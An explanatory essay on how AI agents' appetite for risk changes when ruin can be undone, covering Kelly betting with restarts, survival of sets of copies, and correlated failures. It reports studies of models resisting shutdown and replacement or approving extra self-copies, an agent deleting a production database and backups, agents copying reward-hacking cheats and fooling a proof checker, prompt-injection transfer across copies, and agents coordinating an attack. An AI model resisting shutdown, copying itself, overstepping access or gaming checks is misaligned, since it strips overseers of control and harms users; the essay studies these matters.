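Once the restart is certain, whether staking everything beats staking the Kelly fraction depends on the seed capital, b₀. For an agent with $25, staking the Kelly fraction on the next toss gives an expected logarithmic gain of 0.020. Staking everything gives 0.6 ln 2 + 0.4 ln(b₀/25), which is higher if b₀ is above about $9.30. The restart also favours staking everything over staking nearly everything, because an agent that stakes 99% and loses still has 25 cents, so it is not ruined and nobody restarts it.

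### Whether a copy's survival counts

All this assumes that the agent cares about what happens after the restart as if the restored agent were itself. Whether it does depends on its goals.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. A system trying to make paperclips, for example, can expect fewer paperclips if somebody destroys it. Its survival is only a means to that end, so another system with the same goal might do just as well. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, concludes that software able to make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular instance, but has a strong reason to make sure that something continues to pursue its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal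 might destroy itself to let the stronger one act freely.

The argument does not apply to an agent that values its own continued running or the rewards it receives itself. If such an agent regards the restored copy as somebody else, the copy's prospects are worth nothing to it. The limit in the example then falls from 64% back to 33%, even with a perfect backup. If it values the copy's prospects half as much as its own, the limit is 44%. Nobody knows in advance how much a given model will value a copy's prospects. *Risk-Averse AIs*, which proposes paying AI systems to cooperate, therefore recommends paying every instance separately, so that the offer works whether or not instances care about one another.

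An experiment suggests that training can shift a model along this scale quite easily. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to give a particular answer to what "I" refers to. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that described what the model was but expressed no wishes or values. They then described a plan to shut the model down, delete its weights and hand its work to a replacement, and asked whether it approved.

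| What the model learned to call "I" | Approves of an identical copy as replacement | Approves of an unrelated system as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 47% | 58% |
| This running instance | 11% | 5% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |

The models that identified with their goal were the most willing to be replaced by a copy, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument. About half the time they also accepted replacement by an unrelated system with a different goal, perhaps because the scenario left open whether some other system still pursued their own goal. The models that identified with the running instance usually refused both kinds of replacement.

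The untrained models' results are harder to interpret. These models almost never identified an identical copy as themselves, and they accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more often than a copy. Their 47% therefore probably reflects a general willingness to go along with the plan, and is weak evidence about whether they valued the copy's survival. All these results come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so they may not predict what an agent would do with real money or a real shutdown.

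The same training also made the models more likely to approve extra copies of themselves. When Hao and Ho proposed making a copy that would not improve the work, the untrained models approved 15% of the time, compared with 42% to 53% for models trained to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences. A model that is less opposed to losing one copy may therefore also be more likely to make others.

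### Paying for extra copies

An agent can also make copies of itself before it takes a risk, so that one may succeed if another fails. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple learning program that decides how many copies to send on a task. Each copy adds a penalty, but only the most successful one earns the reward.

This rule changes which risks are worth taking. In one example, a stable option pays 10 on average with little variation, and a noisy option pays 5 on average with wide variation, so a single copy does better with the stable option. With two copies, the better result averages 22 if both take the noisy option and 11 if both take the stable one. Copying therefore favors the noisy option, even though nobody restores a copy that fails.

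Wolfe and colleagues tested the program on a grid with three bridges, one short and narrow, one long and wide, and one in between. A setting called noise determined how often a copy accidentally stepped sideways, which could make it fall off. With no noise, the program learned to send one copy. As noise rose, it sent two or three, provided that the penalty for each step was small. When noise and the penalty were both high, it went back to sending one, because even three copies could not reliably get across and each extra copy added to the total penalty.

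In those trials, the program could send only one copy over each bridge. When Wolfe and colleagues lifted that limit, the program often sent several copies over the short, narrow bridge, because one copy's fall did not make another's more likely. They then broke one bridge at random in each trial, so that every copy on it was lost, and the program learned to spread its copies over at least two bridges.

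Noisy options have an advantage only when the best result is the only one that counts. This is true of a search party, which needs just one robot to find the survivor, but not of a group of betting copies, which has to bear every loss. If the two copies in the example had to add up their results, the stable option would yield 20 on average and the noisy one 10.

### Do language-model agents take more risk when failure is reversible?

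In theory, then, an agent that expects to be restored should take more risk. Some evidence suggests that language models can follow this kind of reasoning. Jarne Ornia and colleagues had five models play a game with a starting budget of $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and play stops when the money runs out. If the game lasts three rounds, the best first move is the golden coin, which gives an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for the silver coin. If it lasts ten rounds, the silver coin is the better first move.

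All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when they could reason at length, and silver when the researchers told them to keep their reasoning short. The other two models, which lack built-in reasoning, chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer these results as an illustration, not as statistical evidence, and the models are now old.

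Other experiments give reason to doubt that models consistently respond to the consequences of failure. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a common fund that protected the group from a loss. Most models gave roughly their fair share at every level of risk, including zero. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its fair share at high risk.

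The wording of a prompt can also matter a great deal. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested models on a bet that loses 10 cents per dollar on average. The models went bankrupt in 11.5% of runs with a bare prompt and in 59% with a prompt that included all five of the study's additions. Two of those additions stated the payout and the chance of winning, which together showed that the bet was a bad one.

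Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of reversibility in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. Their agents handled requests such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation when two reservations might fit the name. In most runs the action was final. For 13 models, the researchers added a version in which they stated in the tool's description that the action could be undone, and gave the agent a second tool for undoing it.

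Some models acted more often when they could undo the action. When a request named one record clearly and then described another in words that fitted two, the increase was 21 to 44 percentage points for four of the 13 models. When the search tool's description warned that it showed only the first match, the increase was 29 to 38 points for three models. The other models may have had little room to change, since 23 of the 36 models in the wider study acted at least 90% of the time with that search tool even when the action was final.

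The agents rarely used the chance to correct their mistakes. In one version, the search counted a second match but didn't show it. Twelve models went ahead in some runs, and 11 of them told the user about the other match in no more than half of those runs. Unless users know there may be something to undo, an undo tool is of little use to them.

This is evidence that reversibility can encourage action, but the situation differs from ruin. A wrong cancellation is a loss for the user but not for the agent, which keeps running either way. Zhao and colleagues also did not run the reversible version on the newest Claude and GPT models, which never acted when the search listed or counted a second match.

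Agents do not always heed a warning that something is irreversible. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), agents could travel back in time once to change a fact, but they could not change any fact they had already read about. Four of the five models read the record they needed to leave unread in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. Repeating the warning on every record prevented most of these mistakes in three of the four models, which suggests that they understood the rule but did not reliably apply it.

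Several studies vary the threat of termination rather than the chance of restoration, with mixed results. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) told an agent managing a company's finances that it would lose its job if the company kept making losses, and found that such pressure can lead models to misbehave. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents had to risk their survival to fetch treasure. GPT-4o often turned back and succeeded only a third of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 always succeeded.

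Research on undo tools mostly examines whether agents can recover from mistakes. *UndoBench* (2026) tests this on 36 tasks in areas such as payments and databases. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) compares agents that can return to an earlier state with agents that do not know about this option. That comparison cannot separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of knowing that mistakes are reversible.

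Developers may also respond to easy recovery. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) suggest that if mistakes are easy to undo, developers will let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, to avoid asking for confirmation. They have not measured this effect and present it as a hypothesis, noting that researchers still dispute a similar claim about seat belts and careless driving. They propose that every reversal should permanently lower the agent's reputation score, even when it leaves no damage, so that failure still has a consequence.

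As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which researchers would tell an agent how likely it is to be restarted after going broke, and with how much money, and then measure how much it stakes. Researchers could easily run one by adding a sentence to Jarne Ornia and colleagues' ten-round game saying that a player who runs out of money starts the next round with $1. The golden coin would then leave the player with either $11 or $1 after the first round, and the silver coin with $2. A model that takes restoration into account should switch from silver to gold.

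## How long a set of copies lasts before the last one is lost

So far, an agent's return from ruin has depended on an owner or a supervisor who starts it again. Copies that run at the same time can also replace one another, as Sandberg and Armstrong proposed, and this moves the absorbing state. A single instance reaches it when that instance fails, but a set of copies reaches it only when no copy is left. (Stored backups can postpone the end further if something outside the set will start them.)

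### Counting copies like a gambler's money

The mathematics comes from research on file storage. *Analysis of Durability in Replicated Distributed Storage Systems* (Ramabhadran and Pasquale, 2010) models a system that tries to keep N copies of a file on separate machines. Each copy fails at rate λ, so when i copies are left, the total failure rate is iλ. The system replaces each missing copy at rate μ, so the total replacement rate is (N − i)μ. The number of copies changes by one at a time, and once it reaches zero it stays there.

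Ramabhadran and Pasquale compare this to gambler's ruin, with copies in place of money. The gambler in the first section could escape ruin because her fortune could grow without limit. A set limited to N copies is certain to lose its last copy eventually, and only the time this takes can change.

To find the average time, let h_i be the average time it takes to go from i copies to i − 1. Write a for the failure rate iλ and b for the replacement rate (N − i)μ. The next event comes after 1/(a + b) on average. With probability b/(a + b) it is a replacement, and the set then has to fall two steps instead of one:

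h_i = 1/(a + b) + [b/(a + b)] × (h_{i+1} + h_i)

Solving for h_i gives h_i = (1 + b × h_{i+1})/a. When all N copies are running, there is nothing to replace, so b is zero and the first step down takes 1/(Nλ) on average. The formula then gives the time for each later step from the one before it, and the sum of all N steps is the average life of the lineage.

Suppose copies last 30 days on average and each missing copy takes a day to replace. On average, a set of three copies drops to two in 10 days, from two to one in another 15 × (1 + 10) = 165 days, and from one to none in another 30 × (1 + 2 × 165) = 9,930 days. The set therefore lasts about 10,100 days, or 28 years. The last step takes so long because the one remaining copy nearly always produces another before it fails.

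| Copies kept | Average life of the lineage | Average life if one event also destroys all copies every 730 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 29 days |
| 2 | 495 days | 295 days |
| 3 | 10,100 days | 680 days |
| 4 | 234,000 days | 728 days |

When copies fail independently, adding copies can more than make up for riskier behavior. If taking more risks halves the average life of each copy to 15 days, three copies last only about 1,400 days. A fourth copy raises that to about 16,800 days, longer than three cautious copies would last.

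A set of copies can last a long time even if each copy bets all its money on every toss of the 60% coin. Suppose each copy has its own money and its own coin, which it tosses at random times, once a day on average. A copy then lasts two and a half days on average. If each ruined copy gets a new stake after a day on average, a set of three lasts an average of 17 days before all are ruined at once, and a set of ten lasts about 79 years. Somebody has to supply nearly three new stakes a day to keep the ten going. If all ten bet on the same toss, however, the set lasts two and a half days on average, the same as a single copy.

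### An event that destroys every copy

The last column of the table adds such a shared risk, an event that destroys all the copies once every 730 days on average. The rates of the two kinds of total loss roughly add up, so the average life of three copies is 1/(1/10,100 + 1/730), or about 680 days. Adding more copies cannot raise this average above 730 days.

Faster replacement hardly helps against a shared risk either. Replacing lost copies in half a day instead of a day makes three copies last almost four times as long when they fail independently, but only about 5% longer with the shared event.

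In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues model shared risk by assuming that one failure makes the next come sooner. They multiply the average time to the next failure by a factor α, which is 1 when failures are independent. Each extra copy then multiplies the life of the set by α times the ratio of a copy's life to its repair time. If a copy lasts 30 days and takes one day to repair, an extra copy multiplies the life of the set by 30 when α is 1 and by 3 when α is 0.1. With these numbers, extra copies keep helping as long as α is above 1/30. Baker and colleagues call the factor a vast simplification and estimate that it can vary by at least five orders of magnitude. The model also leaves out any event that destroys all copies at once, so it is too optimistic when such an event is possible.

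### Failures that nobody notices

The example assumes that a missing copy takes a day to replace, including the time it takes to notice the failure. Noticing can take far longer if nobody uses the backup. Baker and colleagues describe two disks holding the same data, where most faults give no sign when they happen. If nobody checks the disks, the data lasts 32 years on average and has a 79% chance of being lost within 50 years. Checking three times a year raises the average to about 6,100 years and cuts the chance of loss to 0.8%, as long as the disks fail independently.

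A system can also make the opposite mistake of replacing a copy that is still intact, since a copy that stops responding may only have lost its connection. Ramabhadran and Pasquale (2007), in *Analysis of the Durability of Replicated Distributed Storage Systems*, simulated machines that last a month on average and are offline half the time, for about 12 hours at a time. A system that kept three copies and waited a day before replacing an unresponsive one made about 15 new copies per machine lifetime. With a three-day wait, it made about three. If the system discarded any copy that came back after being replaced, the data lasted longest with a wait of two and a half to three days.

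Replacing a missing copy too soon is more dangerous for an agent than for a file, which is only a spare if it turns up again. An agent that turns up again may keep betting. If it shares an account with its replacement, both may bet on the same toss and double the intended stake. A restored agent that repeats an unrecorded bet doubles the stake in the same way.

### What an average life leaves out

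Storage engineers call the average time before a system loses data its mean time to data loss. Greenan, Plank and Wylie argue in *Mean time to meaningless* that engineers should stop using this measure. It averages over an unlimited future, so it can produce figures such as 1,400 years for equipment that nobody will keep that long. An owner needs to know the chance of losing data in the first year, or in the first ten years.

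The average life of a lineage can make it seem safer than it is. In the three-copy example, the average is 680 days, or nearly two years, but the chance that the lineage dies out in the first year is a little over 40%. Half of all such lineages would be gone after about 470 days.

Greenan and colleagues also criticise the calculation for treating old disks as no more likely to fail than new ones, although real disks wear out, and for discarding any progress on a repair whenever another disk fails. They recommend simulating realistic failures and reporting the expected amount of data lost in a stated period. For an agent, the equivalent measure is the chance that no copy survives the period. The 28-year figure for three independent copies is therefore useful mainly for comparison with two copies or four. It would work as a forecast only if the failure rates stayed the same for decades.

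### Copying without a ceiling

A lineage may also keep growing instead of stopping at N copies. Suppose each copy fails at rate λ and makes another copy at rate β, independently of the others. This is called a branching process. However many copies there are, the next event is a new copy with probability p = β/(β + λ) and a failure otherwise, so the number of copies changes like the fortune of a gambler who bets one unit at a time. If copying is faster than loss, a lineage that starts with n copies dies out with probability (λ/β)^n; otherwise it is certain to die out.

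If each copy lasts 30 days on average and makes a new copy every 20 days, p is 0.6, the same as for the coin. The chance of dying out therefore falls from 67% with one copy to less than 2% with ten, as it did for the gambler with one unit or ten. If a shared event can destroy every copy, the lineage is certain to die out, because that event will happen eventually no matter how large the lineage grows.

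Machines and money limit how many copies can exist, and ecologists have studied how a similar limit affects survival. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande 1993) models a population that grows exponentially up to a ceiling K. If the population tends to grow and individuals live and die independently, the average time to extinction rises almost exponentially with K. If good and bad conditions affect everyone at once, it rises only as a power of K. If the long-run growth rate is negative, it rises only with the logarithm of K, so a large population lasts little longer than a small one.

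Lande's long-run growth rate is the average growth rate minus half the variance that shared conditions cause. Large shared swings can therefore make a population shrink in the long run. This growth rate is closely related to the one that the Kelly fraction maximises, and the population shrinks like the fortune of the player who stakes half her money on each toss.

We can apply this to the coin. Suppose all copies bet on the same toss, pool their money, and keep as many copies running as the money can support, up to a large ceiling. If they stake 20%, each toss raises or lowers the number of copies by 20%. The effect of doubling the ceiling depends on the stake:

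| Share staked on the common toss | Effect of doubling the ceiling on the average time to extinction |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 times as long |
| 20% (Kelly fraction) | Twice as long |
| 30% | About a quarter longer |
| 50% | About 20 rounds longer |

When the copies share their risks, size therefore protects a cautious lineage much better than an aggressive one. At a stake of 50%, raising the ceiling a thousandfold adds only about 200 rounds.

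In Lande's model, each catastrophe leaves a fixed share of the population alive, unlike the event in the three-copy example. He finds that extinction time then also rises as a power of the population ceiling, K, and criticises earlier researchers for overstating the danger. But a population needs fast growth to benefit much from a higher ceiling. If each catastrophe leaves 13.5% alive, the population must be able to grow about 600-fold in the average interval between catastrophes for extinction time to rise faster than in proportion to K.

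### How often machines fail together

*Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, by Ford, Labelle and colleagues, reports a year-long study of how often machines failed together in dozens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. Failures counted as a burst if each came within two minutes of the one before. About 37% of failures were part of a burst of two or more machines, compared with about 8% expected if failures were unrelated.

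Many bursts had a physical cause. Ford and colleagues define a failure domain as a set of machines that are likely to fail together from a common cause, such as a shared power cable or network switch. Racks were an important example. Only 3% of the bursts that affected ten or more machines had every affected machine in a different rack.

Ford and colleagues then calculated how long it would take, on average, for every copy of a piece of data to become unavailable at the same time:

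| Copies | If failures were independent | With the failures Google measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,000 days | 147,000 days |
| 3 | 1.35 billion days | 6.8 million days |
| 4 | 2.75 trillion days | 140 million days |

A fourth copy would make the data last about 2,000 times as long if failures were independent, but only about 20 times as long with the measured failures. Placement matters more, since two copies in each of two data centres last 77 times as long as four in one, even if recovery between the centres takes a day. The 77-fold figure assumes that data centres fail independently.

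Fewer than 10% of these failures lasted longer than 15 minutes, and the vast majority destroyed no data. The figures are therefore a better guide to how often all copies of an agent would be unavailable than to how often they would all be permanently lost.

*Tiered Replication* (Cidon, Escriva and colleagues, 2015) concludes that two copies are enough to protect a cluster against permanent losses from independent failures, but that three copies on randomly chosen machines are not enough against failures that hit many machines at once. Its main example, based on reports from Yahoo and LinkedIn, is a power cut about once a year after which 1% of the machines never recover.

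This finding implies little danger for a single agent. A cluster of 5,000 machines holds millions of pieces of data, so when 50 machines fail, at least one piece will almost certainly lose all three of its copies. The chance of that happening to any particular piece is about one in a million, so an agent with three copies on randomly chosen machines would almost always survive such a power cut. It is in much more danger if its operator has put all three copies in the same rack or, more likely, under the same account.

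### Accounts as failure domains

Copies in different places can still depend on one account, contract or administrator. Baker and colleagues warn that when one administrator controls every copy, a single mistake can damage them all.

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost a large part of its computer systems in May 2024. According to UniSuper (2024), in a statement agreed with Google Cloud, the fund kept duplicates in two geographies, but the deletion of its "Private Cloud subscription" removed both. Backups with another provider limited the data loss and helped the recovery. Members had nearly two weeks of disruption, according to ITPro's *‘Multi-cloud all the way’*.

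ITPro also reported that Google had deleted the fund's whole account, including its backups, but Google Cloud's later review, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), contradicts this. It says the deletion affected one of the fund's several private clouds, which ran across two zones of a single region. A Google employee had left a field blank when setting it up, so the system gave it a one-year term and deleted the duplicates in both zones when the term ended. Backups in Google's separate storage service were in the same region but did not share that expiry date. They survived and helped with the recovery, so the data was not saved by a second provider alone.

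In April 2026 an AI agent caused a similar loss at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used a single command to delete the main database and the backups attached to it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old.

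The hosting company, Railway, later recovered all the data. According to its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a key on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Deletions made through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that deleted data immediately. The same command also made the backups appear to be gone. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route and to the deletion of backups. It also keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

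The PocketOS agent deleted its user's data, not its own copies. But an agent that manages its own copies would need similar access to start and stop them, so a mistake by one copy could destroy the rest along with their backups. Adding a fourth copy under the same key would not protect against this, but a delay before deletion would give someone time to notice the mistake.

A month later, Railway itself lost access to its Google Cloud machines when Google wrongly suspended its account. Customers' programs on other companies' machines and on Railway's own hardware kept running. But Railway's network relied on a service hosted by Google to find them, so nobody could reach them once its stored routes expired. The outage lasted about eight hours, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). Google restored access to the account within minutes, but the disks, machines and network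 each had to recover separately. Google gave no public explanation for the suspension, according to InfoQ (2026).

Copies that are running but unreachable are of little use to an agent that must place bets or answer customers, even though the lineage still exists. A shared bank account creates the same kind of dependence. If three copies run on machines rented from three different companies but pay the rent from one account, and one copy stakes the whole balance on the coin, there is a 40% chance that none of them can pay.

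## Whether copies of the same model fail together

Copies that run on separate machines and under separate accounts still share their weights, instructions and goal. If these cause every copy to make the same mistake, a lineage of ten copies may be hardly safer than a lineage of one.

### What the correlation measures

The correlation ρ expresses how far two copies' outcomes move together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both fail. When each copy fails with the same probability p, it becomes

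P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each copy fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. We can also read ρ as the difference between the second copy's chance of failing if the first has failed and its chance of failing if the first has succeeded. When ρ is 0.5, these chances are 55% and 5%.

The correlation ρ between two copies depends on their situation as well as on the model. It is 1 when they bet on the same toss of the coin and 0 when they bet on separate tosses, although their weights are identical in both cases.

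To estimate ρ, researchers can run one agent many times on each of many tasks. Let p_i be the chance that the agent fails task i. If nothing but the task connects two copies, they both fail it with probability p_i². Averaging this over all tasks and subtracting p², where p is the average failure rate, leaves the variance of p_i. Hence

ρ = Var(p_i) / [p(1 − p)].

ρ is 1 for an agent that always fails the same half of its tasks and never fails the others, and 0 for an agent that has a 50% chance of failing each task, though both agents have the same overall failure rate.

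### The same model on the same task

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) estimated this ratio, called the intraclass correlation, from 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, where the agent has to combine information from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

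Those models are now old, and at least one newer agent is more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The agent fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. These counts give a ρ of about 0.93. If one copy fails a task from this set, a second copy fails the same task 94% of the time.

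Other agents vary much more. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 programming scenarios five times each. It always passed 15, always failed one, and had mixed results on the other 16. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five agents on 108 long professional tasks. Depending on the agent, the outcomes of 18% to 46% of tasks varied among pass, partial success and failure over five runs.

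Copies presumably get the same result on tasks clearly within or beyond the model's ability and differ on borderline ones, where a chance choice early in the run can decide the outcome. ρ is therefore high for a set of very easy and very hard tasks and low for a set of borderline ones.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) show how much chance matters within a single task. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical spread in scores between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. A larger model scored higher on average than a smaller one, but the smaller model won 28% of comparisons between single runs.

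### One attack, one market or one decision

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. If the trick works on one copy, it will probably work on others with the same weights and instructions. The number of copies it disables depends on how many read the page and how reliably the trick works. If ten copies read it and each has an independent 30% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is less than one in 100,000. If each has a 95% chance, it is about 60%. An attacker who has the weights of an open-weight model can practise in private until the trick is reliable.

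Using several models protects only partially. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that some attacks transfer from one model to another, and that poisoned training data can affect several models at once. Nobody appears to have measured ρ for attacks on working copies of one agent.

Copies can also lose money together by making the same bet. Copies that read the same news with the same weights are likely to favour the same trades, and if they all sell at once, their sales push the price down further. A hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how similar such decisions can be. Twenty firms rank the same applicants for the same kind of job, and each interviews its top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picks a language model at random to do the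 ranking, about 20% get no interview. If all the firms used one model and it always gave the same ranking, 75% would get no interview.

A developer, a provider or a court can stop many copies with one decision. For the copies it covers, ρ is 1, however far apart their machines are. Which copies it covers may depend on something other than location or ownership. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026, for example, separated customers by nationality. A model's retirement is easier to survive, because the developer usually gives notice and the owner has time to move the agent to another model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from everyone who has already downloaded it, although a court can still order a particular owner or host to stop running it.

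Rare events of this kind barely raise ρ, even when they determine how long a lineage lasts. In the earlier example, where copies lasted 30 days on average and a shared event occurred every 730 days, the correlation between two copies' failures on a given day is only about 0.04.

The correlation ρ compares copies two at a time, but a lineage ends only when all its copies fail. Suppose three copies each fail half the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in eight. Now suppose that either exactly one copy fails or all three do, and that these four possible outcomes are equally likely. Each copy still fails half the time and every pair still has a ρ of 0, but all three fail together one time in four.

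Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and finds the same problem in real models. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs implied 2.3%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But it suggests that a forecast based on ρ alone would make a lineage look safer than it is.

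### Habits that pass between copies

Copies that start out behaving differently can become more alike if they see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, registering the design and predictions of each in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

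Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions that showed whether each was accepted. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the agents influencing one another were mainly copies of the same model.

Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed cheats went on to cheat. Seeing code that passes the test may be enough to lead agents to cheat, however the code is labelled.

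Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so exposure does not always spread a habit.

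Whether copies fail together also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Copies of a model that resists a habit may therefore all avoid it, which is a harmless form of correlation.

One result suggests that restarting a copy can remove a bad habit. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the record had been empty. So a restored copy may lose most of the habit unless it rereads the record that spread it.

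Agents can react differently to a shared discovery. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs, one of which found a way to fool the automatic checker. Its false proofs entered a library that all the agents used, and other agents copied them. But according to tbreak, about 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints.

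The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that, outside controlled experiments, it is hard to tell whether agents influenced one another or were inclined to act alike from the start. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined one attack, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR.

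### Copies that do different work

The evidence from repeated runs applies to copies that attempt the same task. Most copies of a commercial agent work for different clients on different tasks, and there is a strong case that their failures have a low correlation. Identical weights give two copies the same average failure rate, but don't make them fail at the same time.

Two copies of GPT-6 Astra given the same task, chosen at random from the 50, both fail 12% of the time. If each copy's task is chosen independently, both fail only 1.6% of the time. The correlation between their failures falls from 0.93 to about 0 without any change to the agent.

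This protection weakens when the copies' circumstances change together. A market crash can affect clients in every country, and an update to a widely used tool can confuse every copy that relies on it. Unusual conditions may also expose weaknesses that ordinary work does not. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written programs were more likely to fail on the same inputs when those inputs were extreme or unusual. Part of the increase may be because the researchers ran about twice as many tests of that kind, and their measure of overlap grows with the number of tests.

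Low correlation between copies' failures in ordinary work is only weak evidence that they would fail separately in a crisis. An owner who has watched a hundred copies fail at unrelated times for a year has learned little about how they would fail in an event that happens once in ten years.

### Mixing models, prompts and strategies

An owner can try to lower ρ by making the copies less alike. The easiest way is to give them different prompts, but this seems to achieve little. Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then combined five programs at a time by majority vote. Groups of programs written with the same kind of prompt achieved 42% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given, and groups with different prompts achieved 44%.

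Changing the model helped more. Five programs from one model achieved 24% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for programs from several models, though even the mixed groups were far from independent.

Different models can make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that agents from several companies had written to the same specification, a simplified missile-defence system. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs had to find the smallest circle around three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Majority votes among three programs still failed only about a third as often as single programs.

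Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors with each other across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for chance agreement and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. These figures measure which mistakes models make, not how often they fail together, so they are not values of ρ. But when copies bet, choosing the same wrong answer means losing on the same side of the bet.

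Studies that do measure ρ find moderate values across different models. Chen's 15 models from nine providers had average correlations of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent models:

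n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of models. Nine models with a ρ of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of extra models would raise the figure above 2.6. By the same formula, copies with a ρ of 0.7 are never worth more than 1.4 independent copies. The formula concerns averages and votes, however, and does not give the chance that at least one copy survives.

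*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions. Mixing models may therefore protect a lineage that needs only one survivor much better than it protects one whose members must share every loss.

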